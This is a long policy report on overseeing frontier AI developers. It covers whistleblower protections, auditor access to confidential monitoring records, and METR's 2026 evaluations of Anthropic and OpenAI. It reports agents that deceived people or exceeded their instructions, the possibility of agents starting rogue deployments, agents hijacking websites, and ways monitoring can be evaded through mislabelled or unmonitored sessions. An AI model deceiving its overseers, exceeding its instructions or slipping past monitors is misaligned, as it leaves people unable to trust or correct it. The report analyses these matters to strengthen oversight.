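The European Commission launched its AI Act Whistleblower Tool in November 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, a wider group than California's covered employees. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where people can submit documents in any EU language, follow the progress of their report and answer questions while remaining anonymous. The questions are valuable because an official who receives the tip about 300 closed flags can ask which queue it was, and whether another team had access, without learning who sent it.

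eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* gives the AI Office's deadline for feedback as three months, or six in exceptional cases. Members of the public without a professional connection have a separate complaints tool, which is not anonymous.

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states carry out through national laws, protects whistleblowers against retaliation. It was due to apply to most reports about the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Before then, according to eucrim, confidentiality was the main safeguard. The directive also covers contractors, former staff, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for the whistleblower's actions. It puts the burden of proof on the employer and bars companies from removing these rights by contract. In some circumstances it protects people who go public, for instance when the authorities have failed to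 act in time or the danger is imminent.

The directive protects reports of breaches, so it too leaves a gap for lawful but dangerous conduct, though a smaller one. An employee could argue that closing large numbers of flags unread breaches the AI Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Geography is a larger difficulty, because a dismissal in San Francisco would normally fall under California employment law, and SB 53's list of recipients does not include a European regulator. The engineer could probably use the Commission's inbox, but if her employer identified her, she might have no effective remedy in either the US or the EU.

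### The federal bill

Federal law leaves most of these gaps open. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures of a "substantial and specific danger", but only by government employees, and most private-sector protections cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the danger of the Hugging Face attack and warned a government body.

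U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI company employees. It would protect internal and external reports, and prevent companies from using agreements signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. Senators of both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

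Sayidali and colleagues consider that amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote, since Congress treats the defence bill as one it must pass. However, negotiators often drop amendments from the final version. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. Grassley's bill, like the other pending bills, will lapse in January if Congress has not passed it.

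| | California | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees; for lawful dangers, only covered employees | Employees, contractors, former staff and others with a work connection | Employees; the defence-bill version adds contractors |
| What they can report | Violations of law; catastrophic risks | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers |
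| Anonymous channel | Inside large developers | The AI Office's inbox | None described by its supporters |
| Status | SB 53 in force since January 2026 | Tool open since November 2025; directive due to cover AI Act reports from August 2026 | Pending in August 2026 |

### Agreements that keep staff quiet

A contract can deter an employee from reporting concerns before any question of retaliation comes up. A confidentiality agreement forbids someone to reveal company information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based only on public facts.

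In 2024 OpenAI asked Daniel Kokotajlo, a departing researcher, to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He refused, risking vested equity that Sayidali and colleagues put at nearly $2 million, and OpenAI backed down after media coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws gave them little protection because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

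SB 53 now prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures the law protects, but it does not abolish non-disparagement terms. An agreement could still discourage someone from speaking to a newspaper, an academic or an outside evaluator, since the statute does not list them as recipients of protected disclosures. Some former staff do speak publicly. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control, was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. A general warning like his can influence legislators, but it does not give a regulator evidence of which internal alarms a developer failed to act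 on.

### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers shows how hard it is for outsiders to recognise retaliation. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The Wall Street Journal reported their departures on 1 October.

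OpenAI says the dismissed safety team members mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct and clear violations of its information policies, without giving specifics or linking the dismissals to METR or the attack. OpenAI said publicly on 9 October that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

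The researchers describe their dismissals differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

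In a letter published on 8 October, the three denied leaking to The Information, a technology news site, concerns about whether OpenAI could monitor its Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR, and said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. More broadly, they worried that the dismissals and OpenAI's statements about them had made colleagues afraid to speak, and that OpenAI might use the affair to justify giving outside auditors less access.

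The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to enforce rules about confidential material and executives' email, but it could also use those rules selectively against employees it finds inconvenient. Company policy may also forbid whistleblowers to copy the documents that would support their reports. OpenAI has not published the details needed for a comparison.

SB 53 might not help the researchers even if their account is accurate. METR is neither a government authority nor a manager, so a disclosure to METR does not obviously qualify, and neither does a public letter. They might have a claim if they had raised a violation or a catastrophic risk with someone senior at OpenAI, and if California law governs their contracts. OpenAI would then have to prove its independent reasons in court. Until that or something similar happens, a colleague deciding whether to report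 has only the two accounts to go on, and may worry more about losing a job than about whether these three lost their jobs for reporting.

### Evidence from finance

Research on corporate fraud gives a better idea of how often insiders come forward. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for about 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The media and regulators of particular industries also accounted for more detections than the SEC.

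Financial rewards seem to have made employees more likely to reveal fraud. In healthcare, where people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of what they recover, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Healthcare also differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not account for the whole gap. Employees who came forward often suffered for it. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had seen their job change significantly.

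The SEC has tested rewards on a large scale. Since 2011 it has paid whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, according to its annual report for that year, and its largest award was $279 million. The programme brings in evidence the SEC can use, though award totals do not show how many cases it would have found without the whistleblowers.

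The SEC's whistleblower program shows how much sorting a regulator has to do. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. An AI regulator with a handful of specialists could not handle anything near that volume, even if most reports took only a few minutes to dismiss.

SEC rules also forbid companies from using confidentiality agreements or other means to obstruct people who want to contact the agency. These rules already apply to some AI companies. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate whether the company's agreements broke them. But the SEC's job is to protect investors, so it would be an odd place to report that a developer had ignored the result of a biological-weapons test on its model.

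### What carries over to AI

The lesson about incentives applies most directly, and the current laws fall short of it. SB 53 offers no reward. If California copied the SEC's percentages, the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would produce an award of $100,000 to $300,000, less than the nearly $2 million in equity that Kokotajlo had at stake. An award based on the EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, could be much larger, but the AI Office's tool does not offer one.

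Larger awards could attract speculative reports, or tempt an employee to wait until a problem had become serious enough to earn one. Financial regulators can limit speculative reports by paying only after a successful case. That would be harder for an AI regulator, because the most useful reports prevent incidents, and if nothing has happened there may be no penalty to fund an award. Strong protection against dismissal, with quick interim pay, might help the engineer in San Francisco more than a possible award years later.

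Fraud also differs from failed monitoring because it is usually deliberate, so at least one person knows about it and could confess or reveal it. A classifier can miss an attack without anyone knowing.

This limits what insiders can contribute on each of the five failures. Dropped alarms, missing reports and falsified records tend to have witnesses, such as an analyst whose escalation nobody answered, a lawyer who advised against filing, or an administrator who was asked to delete a log. A developer's own reports are also least reliable on these failures. Unless the regulator can inspect the records itself, a protected employee is probably its best source on them.

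Insiders can report weaknesses that lead to missed detections and coverage gaps, but they cannot say which real incidents slipped through as a result. An engineer who configures the logging knows which traffic it leaves out, and a researcher may have run a test in which a monitor caught only half of the planted attacks. Of the 28 incidents that the first developer in the earlier example lost, its employees had a chance to see the four dropped alarms, but nobody received a flag for the other 24.

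### Fewer people in the room

The number of potential witnesses matters a great deal. If k people know about a problem and each independently has a probability p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each person who knows about a problem independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, a problem known to 40 people has an 87% chance of being reported, and one known to four has a 19% chance. The real figures are likely to be lower because colleagues' decisions are not independent. The same agreement or well-known dismissal can silence all of them, and each may expect somebody else to act. Few people may know about a safety problem, because safety teams are small and companies often restrict access to sensitive investigations for good security reasons. These restrictions also make the reporter easier to identify.

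AI agents further reduce the number of witnesses. Anthropic's internal monitoring already passes only about 50 cases a week to people. If an agent had closed the engineer's 300 flags, there might have been no colleague who saw it and no message explaining why.

Developers could let AI agents report problems themselves. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described contrived tests in which the model contacted the media and law enforcement about apparent wrongdoing after being given computer tools and told to take initiative. An agent has no job or equity to lose. But it can misread a situation, and someone could provoke false reports by planting documents for it to find. Its developer can also retrain it, and whistleblower law is written for employees, so a regulator would have little assurance that an agent's report reached anyone outside the company.

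### Why silence tells a regulator little

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer is concealing or overlooking a serious problem. If there is one, the chance that an employee notices is 60%, and the chance that anyone who noticed tells the regulator is 25%. A report would then arrive 15% of the time. Assume also that nobody makes a false report. After a year without any reports, the probability of a serious problem is

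(0.30 × 0.85) ÷ (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70) ≈ 27%

A year of silence has lowered the estimated probability of a problem by only three percentage points. If better protection raised the chance of reporting from 25% to 75%, silence would lower the estimate to 19%. Even if everyone who noticed a problem reported it, the estimate would still be 15%, because employees would have nothing to notice in 40% of the cases where a problem exists. Silence would not change the estimate for a problem that nobody could have noticed.

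Evidence from finance gives some support for this caution. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) examined companies that had to change auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, which exposed their accounts to unusual scrutiny. It estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. Most frauds stayed hidden even though financial regulators had decades of experience, mandatory audits and established whistleblower laws.

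A letter that Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published in September raises a similar possibility at OpenAI. The letter asks why the company had not disclosed incidents in which its agents may have used other websites to coordinate. It cites researchers who suggest that OpenAI knew by June about the hijacking of a German website. If the researchers are right, some employees knew too, and any of them may have reported it confidentially without the public hearing of it.

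SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish anonymised, aggregated information about whistleblower reports each year from January 2027. A low total may reflect employees' distrust of the channels rather than an absence of problems. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) found that American companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, most likely because employees trusted the channel and managers learned of problems early. A regulator that saw no reports from a developer with thousands of staff should ask how many of them knew the channel existed and what happened to the last person who used it.

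## How auditors can examine confidential records securely

An auditor here is an independent outside evaluator who checks a developer's models, records or practices against stated claims or standards. Auditors can look for problems that no employee has reported. Most of the records that would show whether monitoring works are confidential, so what an audit can establish depends heavily on what the auditor may see and under what conditions.

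### What an auditor needs

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that in late 2025 most outside evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. That is enough to test whether a model will help someone break into a network. It reveals very little about whether the developer would notice. For that, an auditor needs the company's own records and people:

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer |
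|---|---|
| System inventory | Where do models and agents run, and who can start them? |
| Raw records | What did they do, including activity that no monitor flagged? |
| Alert queue | How many flags are waiting, and how long have they waited? |
| Review decisions | Who closed each flag, and for what reason? |
| Staffing records | Are there enough reviewers for the number of flags? |
| Incident files | What did the company know, and when? |
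| Interviews | Does the work follow the written procedure? |

These records are most useful in combination. Suppose a company's monitors raise 400 flags a week and a careful reviewer can handle 50, so the company needs eight reviewers. If it has only three, the backlog should grow by 250 flags a week. An auditor who finds no backlog should ask who closed the other flags.

Policy documents cannot replace this evidence. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of AI developers, and its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that documentation describes how a safeguard is meant to work and gives limited insight into how it performs in practice.

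### Testing one claim

An auditor checking the statement "all internal agent activity is monitored" first has to settle what "monitored" means. It could mean that a capable model reads each full transcript before the agent acts, or that a small classifier might sample the log the following week. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough. A company that promised only to make agent activity "subject to monitoring" could pass a compliance review while examining a tiny fraction of it.

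The auditor then needs a list of agent activity compiled independently of the monitoring team. Records of computing use are a good source, because an agent uses computing power whether or not a monitor reads its output. If those records show 10 million agent sessions in a month and the monitoring system has records of only 9.7 million, the auditor needs an explanation for the other 300,000. They might be duplicates, or a research team might have exempted itself from monitoring.

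Even a small share of unmonitored activity can matter. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, note that OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of its internal traffic was not covered by monitoring. Yet its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. If 0.1% of 10 million sessions were not covered, that would be 10,000 sessions, and the auditor would have to find out what happened in them.

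The auditor can next check the rules that determine which monitor reads each session. Software labels the sessions, and the stronger monitors, or all of them, can miss a session that is mislabelled. METR found such a weakness at Anthropic, where changing a single setting could cause this. The auditor can read the labelling code, then start a harmless agent and see whether a record of it appears. The auditor can also ask engineers which teams are exempt and why, then compare their answers with the system's settings.

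Finally, the auditor traces some flags through to the end of the monitoring process. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring, and that it sometimes updates filters without measuring the effect on recall. A later filter may therefore discard a flag that the monitor raised correctly.

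The auditor would then probably endorse a narrower claim, such as "in May, monitors read the output of 97% of the agent sessions in the company's computing records, and most of the rest came from two research teams." A regulator could use that claim, but it depends on the computing records being complete, which the auditor has either checked or assumed.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor accepted without verifying. Their estimates of readiness and cost date from January 2026, and they consider the costs very uncertain.

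| Level | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Versions of one model through its programming interface; some internal documents; a few interviews. Usually takes weeks | Most of what the company says | Feasible, with pilots done; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several teams. Takes months | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving anyone | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
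| AAL-3, high | Any system, process or decision, including full access to all models, over several years | That the monitoring tools work as intended and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent audit teams | That nobody has an entirely new way to cheat or to break well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

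The paper recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. An AAL-1 audit does little to check internal risk monitoring, because the auditor spends most of the time on the model. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which the auditor reads escalation logs and compares written policy with what staff do. METR's on-site assessments in 2026 lasted three weeks at Anthropic and six days at OpenAI, well short of the months AAL-2 requires.

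Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out material deception by the company. At AAL-2, a dishonest company could steer the auditor towards a well-kept queue. At AAL-3, the auditor can open any queue and would catch most concealment, but still relies on the company's own systems. If someone had altered the software that writes the logs, the logs could be false but consistent, and the auditor could read every one without noticing. AAL-4 adds evidence that is harder for the company to control, from sources such as physical tests on a sample of chips to detect tampering, whistleblowers who are rewarded for reporting, and separate teams that do not rely on one another's tools.

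The underlying difficulty is proving that the records are complete. Staff can quickly switch off a safety feature or carry model weights out on a USB stick, and an auditor who has read thousands of genuine documents may see no sign of either. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 with the verification of arms control treaties. They considered AAL-4 infeasible when they wrote, and the dates they gave for the two highest levels assumed that significant investment would start soon.

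### Ways to protect the records

Security methods restrict what an auditor can see, keep or do, and each restriction makes some error or lie harder to catch.

The oldest method is for auditors to read records on the developer's premises. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides lockable offices and read-only access to relevant systems. In American patent lawsuits, one side's experts read the other's source code on a secured computer without taking copies away. On-site reading lets auditors see the records provided in full, and it keeps the developer's files off the auditor's own network, which may be easier to attack. But the developer chooses which records to provide, and an auditor without copies cannot recheck a finding after leaving. Another auditor would have to visit to reproduce it.

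Laptops managed by the developer make longer reviews practical. The developer can block copying, log every file the auditor opens and withdraw access at once. But the log also shows the developer what the auditor is interested in. If staff see the auditor open the records of 300 flags that were all closed in one afternoon, they can guess the next request and prepare for it. To prevent this, a third party could hold the log and release it only if a leak is suspected.

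Small cleared teams limit how many people know a secret. METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output, and new staff practise deflecting awkward questions. Gomez and colleagues suggest dividing access by role. Generalist auditors would read policies, staffing and finance records on ordinary systems, while technical specialists would examine security incidents and dangerous-capability tests in rooms with no outside network connection. These restrictions mean that fewer people can notice a mistake, and possibly nobody sees all the evidence. The generalist who knows that the company has three reviewers may never meet the specialist who knows that it has 400 flags a week, so a lead auditor has to combine their findings.

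With remote analysis, the auditor sends a program to run on the developer's records and receives only the result. The program might count agent sessions without a monitoring record and return one total per team. The developer can inspect the result before it leaves, as secure research centres do with health data. This method suits questions about coverage and delay. It works less well when a result is surprising, because the auditor cannot read the odd cases to find out what happened. The auditor also has to trust that the developer supplied the full dataset and ran the program unchanged.

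An AI model can read the sensitive records and summarise them for the auditor without names, methods or code. The summary may leave out an important detail. This is more likely if the developer's own model writes it, because a monitor and a summariser built on the same model may miss the same things. The auditor can compare a random sample of summaries with the originals, but even if all 60 summaries in a sample were accurate, about one in 20 overall could still be misleading.

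Protected computing environments use special hardware that lets an auditor run tests on a developer's data without seeing the data. The developer can't see the tests either, so it can't prepare for them. OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Both sides must trust the hardware's signed statement about which software ran. Even if that statement is accurate, the developer may have loaded incomplete or false data.

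### Users' privacy

A developer can share its own trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement, but its users have not agreed to share their conversations, and the developer's consent is a poor substitute for theirs. Privacy law also restricts access to some datasets.

How much an audit intrudes on users' privacy depends on which failure the auditor is looking for. An auditor can find dropped alarms by reading only conversations that a monitor has already flagged. To find missed detections in customer traffic, a person or an automated system has to examine unflagged conversations, almost all of which belong to people who have done nothing wrong. If one conversation in 10,000 involved serious misuse, a person sampling at random would have to read about 10,000 to find one case.

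An auditor can intrude less by starting with counts, then using a program to narrow the search, and reading full text only where the answer depends on it. Replacing names with codes also helps protect privacy, although people often identify themselves in what they type. Each person's code has to stay the same across conversations, or the auditor won't be able to spot an attack spread over many requests. Records of internal agents raise fewer problems because most of the personal data in them belongs to staff, but staff message channels can mix safety discussions with private matters.

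Anything an auditor takes off site may later be disclosed to others. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer's lawyers may therefore want to remove a lot from a file before sharing it, and they can justify this on privacy grounds. An auditor can check what was removed by reading a few complete originals on site. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

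### Private auditors or public inspectors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Government staff can evidently work for years among commercially sensitive records. Permanent inspectors can watch a backlog build up from week to week, which a visiting auditor can't. But long contact can make inspectors sympathetic to the company, so the nuclear regulator rotates its inspectors, and senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

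The precedents only partly apply to AI. A nuclear inspector's findings have force because the plant needs a licence, but SB 53 creates no licence for AI developers. Monitoring software also changes much faster than a reactor, so an inspector would have to keep relearning the system.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. They argue that private firms can pay more, hire faster and keep up better with the technology, and that spreading the work among them makes politically motivated investigations less likely. The weakness is that the company usually picks and pays its auditor. Financial auditing rules limit the share of an audit firm's income that may come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. There are few frontier developers, and an AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its income from each. They call for other ways of paying auditors,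 and for a public board that inspects auditors' work and can withdraw their credentials.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. The paper therefore recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical model evaluations, especially those that examine the model's internals, and leave governance and security audits to private firms under public oversight. A public body in the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff for this role. The comparison describes how industries divide auditing work but does not measure which division works best.

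Internal risk monitoring falls on both sides of that line. Checking queues, staffing and access settings resembles an ordinary security audit, which private firms can do. A file on someone's attempt to build a biological weapon, or on an AI agent's break-in at a government agency, is closer to the material that Stein and colleagues want public bodies to help examine. Officials with security clearance could also compare such a file with intelligence that private auditors aren't allowed to see. It seems sensible for private auditors to examine the whole system, and for public inspectors to handle the most sensitive files and repeat some of the auditors' work.

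The law has started with private auditors. The White House Accord has each company hire its own auditor. Illinois's frontier AI law, unlike California's and New York's, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. But a private auditor's right to see records comes largely from a contract. If the company refuses to share them, the auditor can do little more than report the refusal, whereas an inspector with statutory powers could demand them.

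### The case for limited access

Developers have good reasons to limit auditors' access. Each extra person with access is another target for thieves, and an audit may not require access to everything. Someone repeating a developer's test, for example, needs the model and the test procedure but not the training data. The Frontier Model Forum says assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", with access varying by purpose, and should show that they can protect secrets before they receive any.

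Some evidence supports matching access to purpose. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three kinds of audit, varying how far the auditor could see into the model, how many queries were allowed and how much computing power was available. More queries and computing power mattered more than deeper access for measuring whether small classifiers treated two groups differently. Catching a developer that passed off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another depended on deeper access. For detecting lies by large language models, access to one layer of the model's internal calculations gave most of the benefit. More queries and computing power can therefore sometimes make up for less access, but this works worst where the developer may be cheating. The experiments covered only models, though Goyal and colleagues say the method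 could extend to logs and documents.

The main reply to the industry is that an auditor often cannot say in advance which information is necessary. METR described the labelling flaw at Anthropic as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. An auditor whose contract covered only the monitored systems would never find an unmonitored one. Charnock and colleagues propose reversing the default, so that auditors get any relevant information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.

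The two positions are closer than they look, because many of the industry's worries are about records leaving the developer's premises. A developer can let auditors read widely on site while strictly limiting what they copy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised to embed evaluators in the company, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the internal risk team. That goes well beyond the Forum's minimum, but it is voluntary, and a developer that hosts evaluators risks embarrassment and lawsuits that a more secretive competitor avoids.

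### What each depth of access can reveal

Deeper access helps with some of the five failures much more than others:

| Access | Coverage gap | Missed detection | Dropped alarm | Missing report | Falsified record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and selected documents (AAL-1) | Only if the company discloses it | Dangerous abilities that the company's tests missed | No | Rarely | No |
| Sampled records and interviews (AAL-2) | In the areas sampled | A few | In the queues sampled | If a file or witness mentions the incident | Careless changes |
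| All systems, continuously (AAL-3) | Most | Some | Nearly all | Most | Most, unless the logging software is compromised |
| Independent checks on the records as well (AAL-4) | Nearly all | Some | Nearly all | Nearly all | Nearly all |

Dropped alarms are the easiest to find, because the records show each flag and whether a decision followed. Missing reports are the next easiest, since an auditor can compare the incident files with what the company sent to the regulator. To find coverage gaps, an auditor needs an inventory from outside the monitoring system, and even then may learn only that activity went unrecorded, without being able to recover what happened.

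Access beyond AAL-3 hardly helps auditors find missed detections. For the first developer in the earlier example, an auditor with full access could find the four dropped alarms in the queue and identify the unmonitored fifth of activity, where another eight incidents occurred. The auditor could also open the transcripts containing the 16 missed detections, but would have to find them among millions of harmless ones that the monitors also passed.

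## What outside evaluators have found and who controls their reports

An auditor can read widely inside a company but publish only what its agreement with the company allows. METR examined Anthropic several times in 2026, under terms that changed each time. Comparing these engagements gives some idea of what deeper access reveals and how much of it reaches people outside the company.

### The pilot at four companies

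METR ran a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents operating without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. Some companies also told METR privately about incidents.

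METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, though not one that could survive a determined effort to shut it down. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions in order to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality.

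METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could use. No company could veto the public report, though each received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. This gave METR more independence than some of its earlier agreements, which had required it to submit reports for approval.

However, until a company approved the use of its information, it could leave the pilot for any reason without METR announcing its departure. This "silent exit" makes the list of participants hard to interpret. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen a report on four companies. There is no sign that this happened, but a regulator could not rule it out from the published report.

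METR disclosed other compromises. It noted a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note. It rarely contested redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a regulator would want when deciding where to send its few inspectors. METR said it made several of these choices because it needed good working relationships with the companies, and it acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

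### Checking Anthropic's own arguments

METR's other work in the spring started from documents Anthropic had written. In March it reviewed the company's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work or safeguards. METR (2026) received a version that included five passages Anthropic had removed from the public one.

In May METR published a review of a different argument, from Anthropic's February Risk Report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but later evidence, including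 its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

The miscounted answer is a small error, but an outsider can find this kind of error only by comparing a summary with the underlying responses. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as it first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the first to readers. Without the first version of the review, later readers would see only the corrected report and could not tell how reliable the original had been.

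### The October review

METR investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI during the summer, then returned to Anthropic's reports. Its 20 October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. The reviewers' only source from Anthropic was the internal version of its August Risk Report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight.

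Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

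This last finding is the most important one in the review for a regulator. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details that could help someone evade its monitoring. But such details tend to describe weaknesses, so removing them makes the monitoring look better, even if nobody intends this. A regulator who reads only published risk reports should expect them to overstate how well the monitoring works.

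METR could say that the public evidence was too favourable, but without the examples readers cannot tell by how much. METR also relied on a document that Anthropic's staff had written, and the raw records might have changed its view again, in either direction.

### The November assessment

For METR's next publication, its staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

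METR assessed whether AI had sped up Anthropic's own research. Tracking this is part of internal risk monitoring because models that improve faster than a company expects can gain dangerous abilities before its safeguards are ready. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

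The main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered METR's estimate to 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later growth look faster than it was.

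Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain which findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of what it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

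These redactions matter because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another expert might have read it differently, but experts outside the two organisations cannot see it. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

#### What the private report added

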